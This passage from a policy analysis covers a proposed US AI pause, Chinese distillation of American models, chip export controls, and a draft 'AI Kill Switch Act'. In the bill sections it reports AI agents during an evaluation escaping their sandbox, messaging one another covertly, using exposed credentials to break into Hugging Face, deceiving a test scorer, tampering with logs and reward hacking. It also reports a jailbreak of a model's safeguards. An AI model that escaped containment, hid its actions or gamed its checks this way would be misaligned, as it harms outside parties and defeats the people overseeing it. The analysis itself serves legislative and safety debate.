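Huawei's chips are nevertheless already useful. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that they handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Training a new flagship model is harder than running an existing one because thousands of chips must work together reliably for long periods. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo, a consultant, called 2027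 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can do this at a competitive level.

### How much Chinese models owe to American ones

Casar thinks an American pause would slow China too. "Chinese models currently get trained on American models," he said at the Politico summit in September, according to MeriTalk. He was describing distillation, which Toner (2026) defined in Senate testimony as prompting one model to produce outputs that can be used to train another.

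A lab that distills a model sends it a huge number of questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. This saves much of the expensive trial and error that the stronger model learned from. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek once trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

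Chinese companies seem to distill American models on a very large scale. Anthropic reported in September that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic competes with these companies, so its report alone might not be convincing, but the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA also accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation that month. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's gains and credits changes to the model's architecture.

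It is harder to estimate how much the copying matters. The Institute for Progress calculated that America's advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimated that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the one researchers observe. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The figures are consistent, because if a sixteenfold advantage is worth 13 months, a fourfold one is worth half as much (16 is four times four).

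However, few experiments support the estimate, and the benefits of distillation vary a lot from one skill to another, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out. China also has strengths of its own. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, though many work in the United States.

Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation, because a lab that relied on it would struggle to overtake the leaders. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result.

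In a recent crackdown on distillation, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai then missed its November target for its next flagship model, partly because of the safeguards. Another said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Both accounts appear in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

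So Casar is at least partly right. But during an American pause, Chinese labs could keep copying the best existing American models until they had nothing left to learn from them. A pause would therefore slow China more as it approached the frontier.

### What a pause would cost

A simple calculation shows how much depends on distillation. Suppose the American lead is 6.5 months and every American developer stops improving its models on the same day. Suppose also that China would be 13 months behind if it relied on its own research and chips without any copying, and that this independent progress continues at its usual pace.

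In the case Guthrie fears, China keeps advancing at full speed and gains a month for every month of the pause. In a case closer to Casar's, distillation always closes half of the gap that China's own work would leave. After a pause of *p* months, that gap would be 13 − *p*, so the actual lead would be (13 − *p*) ÷ 2. China would gain only half a month for each month of the pause. American companies might also block distillation completely, in which case the lead would grow to 13 months before the pause begins.

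| Length of pause | Lead left if China advances at full speed | Lead left if distillation closes half the gap | Lead left if distillation has ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| Six weeks | 5.1 months | 5.8 months | 11.6 months |
| Six months | 0.5 months | 3.5 months | 7 months |
| Open-ended | China draws level after 6.5 months | China draws level after 13 months | China draws level after 13 months |

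A six-week pause would leave most of the lead intact under all three assumptions. A six-month pause would use up nearly all of it on Guthrie's assumption and just under half on the other two. An open-ended pause would eventually erase the lead unless China stopped as well.

Ending distillation would double the lead, but China would still catch up after 13 months through its own work. To delay that further, the United States would also have to slow China's independent progress.

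The calculation leaves out a lot. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes the gap as the time one country needs to match another's capabilities. Published estimates measure how long China took to match past American models, but matching current ones could take longer. Progress is also speeding up, so a one-month lead may soon matter more than it does today.

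A complete stop is also an extreme case. Limiting computing power instead would set developers back less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing than the last. By the Institute for Progress's figures, American labs that gave up half their computing power would lose a little over three months of their lead.

Holding back finished models would set American labs back even less, according to ChinaTalk. If they delayed each release by six months for safety tests, Chinese labs would have to wait roughly six months longer to copy new models. The delay would give evaluators more time without slowing American development.

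### How much danger a delay would remove

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, according to the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because pretraining is only one part of the work, and Anthropic's other research continued. In the table's six-week pause, by contrast, all American developers stop improving their models.

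One company that delays one stage of training therefore gives up little to China, but it gains very little safety. Waiting before using new models for AI research would do more. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept in place throughout the period of rapid acceleration, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months, and would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to five months. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland's group favors a pause, but that gives it little reason to understate the effect of Anthropic's delay.

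Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so international coordination is probably necessary. Guthrie would reject the pause Lifland wants, but the two agree that a long slowdown by the United States alone would probably not work.

Amodei expects more from an extra year or two. He also accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Under the table's assumptions, stopping completely for a year would leave a lead of at most a month, so his plan depends on slowing development rather than stopping it, or on a larger lead.

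### How chip controls change the sum

The United States can widen its lead by restricting China's access to chips. The Commerce Department's newest rule, which took effect on November 19, requires a license to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission.

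Rented computing makes up about a fifth of China's total and a third of what it can use to train frontier models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The Institute for Progress puts the rented share at nearly a quarter and estimates that smuggled chips provide another fifth. In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented computing that the rule blocks would delay China's frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028. If the rule blocked half, the delay would be five or six months. The delay in capabilities could be shorter, since Chinese companies can also copy or steal models.

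A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Such a loss would slow China's own progress, which blocking distillation alone would not do.

The rule might not work very well. It exempts computing used exclusively for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos, and it does not currently cover data centers inside the United States. Middlemen might lease chips in Japan or Kazakhstan. Washington could also undo much of the benefit by selling more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. But China has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to encourage domestic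 production.

Huawei is unlikely to fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying these figures implies that Nvidia will produce roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028.

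Anthropic argues that closing the chip and distillation loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but its estimate is not far from the Institute for Progress's 13 months. A lead that large would make a six-month pause much safer.

Politicians might not use the lead to slow down, however. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. If politicians always want a bigger lead, chip controls will never make a slowdown acceptable. The controls may also make a deal harder to reach, since Beijing objects to American efforts to hold China back.

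### Whether anyone could verify a joint pause

Frontier training needs many chips, large buildings and a lot of electricity, so inspectors would have physical evidence to look for. The United States and China could declare how many advanced chips they have and where, and inspectors could compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records. Inspectors could then visit data centers, count the chips and monitor the power supply.

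Outsiders can already do some of this from a distance. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI used satellite images to follow the site building by building, and judged that a building was in operation from signs such as moving fans on its cooling towers. It then combined the images with a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and information about chips to estimate that the site had the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips and used 170 megawatts to run its computing equipment.

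Smaller sites would be easier to hide. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, so a secret cluster an eighth of its size would need only about 21 megawatts. It would be too small to match the largest American training runs but might be large enough for useful experiments.

Counting chips is also difficult. Nvidia announced on November 30 that it had deployed technology to track its chips, which would help with American chips but not with Huawei's. Megaspeed, a company under criminal investigation in the United States, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and ChinaTalk cites it as evidence that computing power reaches Chinese companies through middlemen. If Washington has trouble tracking chips that an American company sells, it would have more trouble tracking Chinese ones.

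Inspectors would also have to look beyond the two countries. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers there, according to 80,000 Hours.

The hardest problem is probably knowing what the chips are doing. A pause on development would let companies keep serving their existing models, so their data centers would stay busy and use plenty of power. American companies now use more than half of their computing for techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the results. Much of that work is inference, which means running the model to produce outputs, so from outside it could look a lot like serving customers. Inspectors would need access to software or records that companies and governments would want to keep secret.

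The July letter from AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatures. It says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of frontier development and calls for an international effort to build them. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* called the anti-cheating measures in Kokotajlo's proposed agreement with China "pretty far-out".

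Guthrie is therefore right that a global pause would be hard to enforce today, but verification would not have to be perfect. If the United States had a six-month lead and inspectors could detect a secret Chinese project within two months, it could resume development before it fell behind. A larger lead would allow more time for detection. By extending that lead, chip controls could make an agreement safer for the United States, even as they made China less willing to sign one.

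### Findings that would settle the dispute

The United States could best test whether China would continue frontier training during an American slowdown by offering to limit that training on equal terms, with chip controls open to negotiation. A refusal would make Guthrie's view of China's intentions much harder to dispute, but he would have to reconsider it if China accepted and let inspectors into its largest data centers.

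The next few Chinese flagship models should help show whether China could catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the "real benchmark" will be models trained entirely on Chinese chips. If such a model came close to the American frontier without distillation, Casar's argument would be much weaker. If Moonshot's next flagship were delayed until mid-2027, as a person familiar with its operations expects, and still trailed by a wide margin, a pause of several months would look much less risky.

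Verification needs field trials. Two friendly countries could hide training runs among ordinary customer traffic for inspectors to find, and compare satellite estimates of computing power with operators' records. The trials should measure the largest run the inspectors missed and how long they took to find the others. If they took longer than the American lead over China, Guthrie's objection would stand.

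## Would the bill cover the incidents that prompted it, and would it leave development alone?

When Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, Lieu's office said the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the Hugging Face breach and the Commerce Department's action against two Anthropic models. Lieu has also said that the bill would not slow down how companies build their models. No court or agency has interpreted the bill, so these claims can be checked only by applying the wording of the July 13 draft to particular cases. That wording supports two readings on several important points.

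### The Hugging Face breach

The breach began with a test called ExploitGym, in which OpenAI measured its models' hacking ability by having them break into software. The company had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal server that was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents exploited flaws in that server to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Agents that were stuck on their tasks then looked for the answers elsewhere. On July 10 one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and by July 12 agents had high-level access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters.

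Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform. On July 20, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents.

In their announcement, the sponsors blamed GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later said that an internal research model it had never meant to release had carried out most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Its agents reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

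The bill's exclusion for tests is the main obstacle to covering the breach. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI wrote in July that the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation". Broadband Breakfast asked in November whether the bill would cover an incident that began during an evaluation.

One reading is that the test ended when the agents got out. The draft defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled once agents could reach the internet from it. The agents also broke into the servers of a company that had not agreed to take part. The exclusion presumably exists so that testers can provoke bad behavior without reporting to the government every time they succeed, and that reason no longer applies once the behavior affects an outsider.

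On the other reading, the break-in at Hugging Face was part of the test, because OpenAI was still running ExploitGym and its agents were still looking for ExploitGym answers. The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives draft support this reading. They make red-teaming one kind of structured testing and require it to have a controlled environment, so "other structured testing" could include a test without one.

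A court could rule either way on whether the bill covers the breach. Judges often read a general phrase in light of the specific term before it, so "other structured testing" would also have to take place in a controlled environment. But the literal wording slightly favors excluding the breach, which would be awkward because the bill's sponsors use it as their main example.

Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* points out that the draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Whoever wrote the exclusion had therefore probably not heard of the breach, although OpenAI's agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. Broadband Breakfast's November description of the bill still included the exclusion. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion once a system enters a computer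 whose owner has not agreed to the test.

If the exclusion did not apply, the breach would still have to match one of the four kinds of covered incident. Neither company's account mentions deaths or damage close to $100 million. The breach might qualify as concealment, because Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that agents tried to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheated answers and tried to tamper with logs. But a scorer is not obviously a "monitoring or shutdown mechanism", and an attempt at concealment may not count.

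Loss of control fits better. It requires a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. In August OpenAI described some agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group, a goal nobody at OpenAI had given them. Earlier, in July, OpenAI had described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, which sounds more like an intended goal pursued by forbidden means. Thierer sees the breach in much the same way.

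The strongest case for coverage is earlier conduct that drew much less attention. During training runs in May and June, agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet despite OpenAI's restrictions. The exclusion for testing would not clearly apply, because this happened during training. An OpenAI team noticed some of the activity in late May. If the bill had been in force and had covered the model, the company might have had to send Homeland Security a report by mid-June, about a month before the break-in at Hugging Face.

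OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A legal deadline for reporting the activity might have alerted them sooner, but only if the team that saw it had recognized it as reportable.

The similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta would be harder to cover. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traced the company's incidents to six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Fortune (2026) reported that Irregular had also accidentally given Meta's model internet access.

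Anthropic's tests arguably never met the definition of red-teaming, because the connection was open from the start, though they could still count as "other structured testing". The incidents also don't fit the definition of a loss of control well. Claude's task was to break into a target and retrieve hidden information, and Anthropic saw no evidence that any model had pursued a goal of its own. One model kept attacking after recognizing that the systems were real, but it was still working on the assigned task. An AI system could therefore hack a real company by mistake without causing a covered incident, unless the damage reached $100 million.

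### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organizations. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

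On June 12, officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a company source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic cut off all users that evening.

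On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the capability described in the Amazon report may not have been unusual.

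This was the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Commerce cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

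Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is also doubtful. A user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the model's weights or code, so it is hard to argue that the company has "released" the technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. On June 23 a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

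Lieu's complaint that officials had to improvise is fair. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official told a House committee that no interagency review had preceded the order and that the law did not require one. Lieu's bill would at least require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult Commerce and the intelligence agencies.

But the bill would probably not have let the Secretary do what Commerce did, because no covered incident seems to have occurred. Nobody alleged that Fable 5 had resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or caused deaths or large losses. Officials might have argued that a model whose safeguards have been bypassed is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but then every successful bypass, or jailbreak, would be a loss of control. The draft's examples describe a system altering its own restrictions, not a user getting around them. And because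 the bypass came from researchers, the testing exclusion might also apply.

The Secretary could not have acted on Fable 5's hacking ability alone, but only after, say, a criminal used the model to cause $100 million in damage that Anthropic had not intended. POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described a power over models that the government "deems too dangerous", and Lieu's office said the bill would address models with "insufficient guardrails", but the draft contains neither trigger.

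A Secretary who wanted to act before any incident might read the "credible risk" passage in the instructions for the rule on shutdown controls as permission to make companies restrict a model. A company would have the better argument if it replied that the passage concerns the technical abilities companies must have, and that Congress put the power to give orders elsewhere, with a stricter trigger.

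*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) uses the Fable episode to argue that the government lacks proportionate remedies for risky models. Lieu's bill provides some, but they would not apply to that episode.

Congress could add a trigger for dangerous capabilities, but it would have to set the standard carefully. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over such a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but it also supported giving the government the power to block unsafe deployments, as long as the law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

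### Models that a company keeps for itself

The Hugging Face breach and one of Anthropic's three incidents involved research models that the companies did not plan to release. The bill does not cover a company that keeps all its models to itself, but it is less clear whether it covers a more powerful model that a company keeps for its own use while selling others.

Read literally, the bill seems to cover the internal model. The cost test for a covered technology does not depend on whether the company sells it, so once a company qualifies through one model, its duties would seem to extend to every model it owns that meets the test. The required controls also make sense for an internal model, since OpenAI had to stop the agents' test runs when it discovered the activity in July.

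On the other hand, the bill's conditions refer to offering "such technology" to others and earning revenue from "such technology", and the repeated phrase suggests that Congress would regulate companies only for the systems they sell. Lieu's office also spoke of cases where a "deployed" model goes rogue, and Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering systems that companies offer to third parties.

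The Secretary could include internal models in the first rule, and the draft's national security factor would be a good reason to do so. But a later Secretary could reverse that decision in the next annual update, so it would be safer for Congress to settle the question in the bill.

According to his office, Lieu told CNBC in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. But the draft does not exempt them. If a company published a model's weights but also earned $500 million from hosting it for customers, the bill would seem to cover the hosted version.

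### New models with no revenue behind them

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing from the model in 2025. If each model counts as a separate technology, Fable 5 could not bring Anthropic under the bill until January 2027. By November 2026, Anthropic already had a newer version, Fable 5.2. A model released in November would have only weeks to earn $500 million that year. If it fell short, the bill would not cover it at all the following year.

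Developers now replace their models every few months, so on this reading the bill would often fail to cover a model while customers used it most. Counting each model's revenue separately could also exempt a very large company. A developer with ten models that each earned $400 million would take in $4 billion without meeting the condition.

These results are strange enough that a court would probably look for another reading. It could treat a family of models, or a product built on them, as one technology, or it could hold that once a company qualifies, its duties extend to its new models. The sponsors could remove the doubt by counting a company's revenue from all its AI systems together, which should still exclude businesses that only use AI products.

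### Small unintended acts

The definition of a loss-of-control scenario sets no minimum harm, so it could cover a wide range of the behavior OpenAI describes in its account of its training runs. On May 12 an agent left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. Another agent, whose task was to recreate a piece of software, exploited a flaw in its testing interface and copied the original. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Most cases are simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website.

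If the bill covers internal models, a company might have to report each of these acts. The company could argue that an agent taking a shortcut is still pursuing the goal it was given, but the draft's examples include changing safety restrictions without permission, which is often a way to reach an assigned goal. The same question applies to products already in use. The agent that deleted a company's production database in April, one of Lieu's examples, could count as a loss of control even if the damage was far below $100 million, as long as the underlying model was expensive enough.

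Other parts of the draft limit the consequences. An emergency order must be proportionate, so the Secretary could hardly shut down a model over a stray note. A company that failed to report something trivial could probably avoid a fine by filing the report within 30 days of discovering the mistake. But cautious lawyers would still advise companies to report a great deal, and officials might then overlook a serious warning among many reports of harmless shortcuts.

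A minimum harm threshold would reduce paperwork, but it could also exclude the most useful warnings. The May 12 note hurt nobody, but two months later agents were using messages on the same server to share the credentials that helped them break into Hugging Face. Separate thresholds for reports and orders would be better. Companies could report minor incidents in a periodic summary, while the Secretary could issue an emergency order only after serious harm or when there was strong evidence that it was coming.

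### Whether the bill leaves development alone

Lieu's claim about development accurately describes what the bill directly requires. The four abilities a company would have to maintain concern systems that are running and people's access to them, not training. The draft's heading also refers to a "deployment-corrections framework", which suggests the drafters were thinking mainly of models in use.

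The emergency power is broader, because an order "may include" those four actions but isn't limited to them. If a model hacked another company while it was still in training, the Secretary could argue that halting the training run was a proportionate response. The company would answer that the listed actions are all ways to stop a running system, so an order can include only similar measures. The Secretary's argument seems reasonable for the model involved in the incident, but it would be much weaker if the order stopped work on a different model that had not been involved in any incident.

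Even the listed actions could interrupt training. Reinforcement learning depends on inference, so an order to stop inference on OpenAI's internal model in May would have halted its training. Lieu's claim depends on a distinction between running a model and building one. If the bill covers internal models, that distinction largely disappears for models trained with reinforcement learning.

Such an order could come only after a covered incident, when a responsible company might stop anyway. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs, quarantined the internal model's weights and accepted slower research while it fixed its security. An order would have added little in that case, but it would have mattered more if the company had wanted to continue.

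The Secretary's power to redefine coverage every year is less of a threat to development, because it affects which companies must maintain shutdown controls and gives the Secretary no direct say in what they train. A lower threshold could still burden smaller developers. Bhargava, the Reed Smith lawyer, told TechTarget that the controls would be costly to build. A company planning a model 18 months ahead also could not be sure whether the rules would apply to it.

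The possibility of an order could also change when companies release models, even if the Secretary never issues one. Something similar happened in June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, when another developer limited its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

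Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, said that month that White House reviews of new models were in effect giving supporters of an earlier petition for a six-month AI pause what they had wanted (Kantrowitz, 2026, *AI Budget Increases, Fable's Potential, AI's Cyber Frontier*). The comparison is loose, because a company can keep training new models while it waits for permission to release a finished one. But delayed releases delay revenue, and investors might then put less money into the next model. Foreign customers could also hesitate. POLITICO reported that other governments were increasingly wary of Washington's control over American models.

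These events followed from powers the government already had, so they are only indirect evidence about Lieu's bill. A law that lists the grounds for an order should give officials less room to pressure companies than an improvised use of export law did. But the export controls would remain, so companies would have to plan for both. There is no good evidence yet on whether a shutdown power would reduce investment.

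Lieu could bring the bill closer to his promise by limiting emergency orders to the system involved in the incident and stating that such orders cannot stop a company from training other systems.

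## Would a shutdown order work, and who should give it?

An emergency order under Lieu's bill would instruct a company, so it could stop only what the company controls. Most frontier models run on servers that their developers own or rent, so an order could be very effective at stopping them. It could be much less effective once other people had copies of a model or an agent had moved its work elsewhere.

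### Stopping a hosted model

Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, said in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that whoever deployed an AI agent can stop it by denying it computing power. Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND said in Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that this could be "trivially easy" for a single building, where someone could cut the power or block the internet connection.

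The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out that AI companies spread their systems across data centers around the world and equip them with backups for outages. Those backups make a shutdown harder, because if engineers switch off one site, the software that handles failures may send its traffic to another.

A company would therefore probably start by refusing new requests, ending current tasks, cutting agents off from outside tools and preventing the model from restarting automatically, rather than by cutting the power. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* lists much the same steps.

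Anthropic's same-day response to the June export order is the best evidence that a company can carry out a shutdown order quickly. But the two models involved were behaving normally, so the company did not have to find out what they were doing or where.

Cloud partners make a shutdown order legally harder to carry out. Amazon, for example, offers other developers' models through its Bedrock service. Under the draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order only "the covered entity at issue" to act. Amazon might be a covered entity if it had earned $500 million from the model in the previous year. If not, the developer would have to get Amazon to switch the model off. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with this better because its orders also bind anyone who knows about the order and works with the developer on the suspended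 activity.

IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's technology chief should shut down a model that a business has built products on. An agent may also keep running after its original model is cut off. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today, in an article carried by the Arizona Daily Star, that an agent consists of a model and a "harness", a program of perhaps 20 or 30 lines that gives the model its memory and role. If OpenAI cut the connection, the harness could call a model from Anthropic, then one from Google, then a Chinese one. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop the agent.

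That is too pessimistic for the kind of incident that worries Lieu. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face because the models running them were very good at hacking, and a harness that had to fall back on a weaker model would lose much of that skill. But Nguyen's example does show a gap in the bill. If an agent moved from one developer's model to another's, the Secretary would probably have to determine that a covered incident had occurred at the second company before sending it an order.

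Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has done. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system, which may carry it out after the agent has stopped. The article also cites August guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to restrict network access as well as stop the agent. None of the four abilities in Lieu's bill deals with an agent's own access to outside systems.

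### Copies the company does not control

A company cannot control model weights that it has published or that someone has stolen. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that remotely shutting down a model on someone else's machine requires access to that machine, which the owner can disable.

The FRONTIER Act goes further than Lieu's bill in covering copies of a suspended model. An order would also apply to modified versions and to later models trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, which seems to include distilled models. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them. Someone with no connection to the developer who downloaded the weights before the order could probably keep running them, and a Chinese lab that had copied the model by training on its answers could probably keep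 running its copy.

Thierer is therefore right to object, in remarks reported by Reason, that "American law does not govern Chinese systems or global systems". He thinks this could put American developers at a disadvantage. If a dangerous capability appeared first in a closed American model, the American lead over China might let a shutdown keep it out of general circulation for about half a year.

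Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centers, and "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." This is true of small models, but a frontier model needs far more computing power than a phone has, so there are fewer places to look for one.

Papernot's example of a computer worm needs the same qualification. If AI spread a worm, he said, defenders would have to stop every copy, device by device. But the copies could hardly each contain a frontier model. If they relied on a hosted model, switching that model off would make the worm much less capable, though defenders would still have to clean the infected machines.

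Gates said that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" and become impossible to shut down. The first part has not held up, because OpenAI's agents gained high-level access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters without being told to. The second part still looks right, because the agents depended on models running on OpenAI's machines, and the company could end the test runs. To keep running after that, an agent would have to copy its model's weights to enough suitable chips elsewhere or find another provider to run on. Researchers have found in controlled tests that some models interfere with shutdown or evade monitoring, but Financial Express notes that this does not show a model could defeat a well-designed switch.

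### Whether an order could arrive in time

OpenAI connected the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents on July 20. If Lieu's bill had been in force and had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 4, which was 23 days after the agents gained high-level access to Hugging Face's clusters.

Fifteen days is a common reporting period, also used in SB 53, California's frontier AI safety law, according to KQED. But the June forerunner of the FRONTIER Act added a 24-hour deadline for incidents that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Lieu could easily add a short deadline to his bill, but he should choose a different trigger. Nobody's life seems to have been in danger at Hugging Face, so the 24-hour rule would probably not have applied. A deadline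 for any system that is still out of its developer's control would have fit the case better.

The consultation Lieu's bill requires should not cause much delay, since the draft sets no minimum time and two phone calls might be enough. Finding out what happened takes longer, because the company holds most of the evidence. Even OpenAI did not realize the agents were its own until eight days after they reached the clusters.

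A government order would therefore rarely stop an attack in its first hours. It would matter more in the following days, if a company doubted its own evidence or wanted to restart a profitable system before anyone knew why it had failed.

### What switching off would cost

Papernot told the news agency AFP, in a report NDTV published, that using computing power as a kill switch will get harder as institutions automate more of their work, because legitimate functions will "also grind to a stop". He called the costs "enormous".

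A series of outages in November disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, and affected email, air travel and banking, Giella reported. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said an investigation had found no cyberattack or coordinated operation by another state. Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, called the outages mostly harmless but warned that later ones could be disastrous. Nobody had ordered an AI system to shut down, so the outages show how far essential services share the same technology, but not how much they depend on frontier models.

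The June cutoff of Anthropic's two models is a closer comparison. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, it lasted until July 1. Mondaq noted that British customers lost the models without warning. But Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, so few businesses could have come to rely on it. Switching off a model that hospitals had used for a year would be a much harder test.

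A shutdown would also affect some users more than others. Darren Guccione, who heads the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that large companies can afford to invest in a range of models, while smaller ones are more likely to depend on the same few. A few hours without a model would be a nuisance for most of them, much like any cloud outage. It could be dangerous for a clinic that used one to check prescriptions, unless the staff had another way to check them.

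Lieu's draft bill would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rule for companies, but it would not require the Secretary to consider how a shutdown would affect hospitals or banks before ordering one in an emergency. Congress could fix this by adding the same requirement to the passage on orders.

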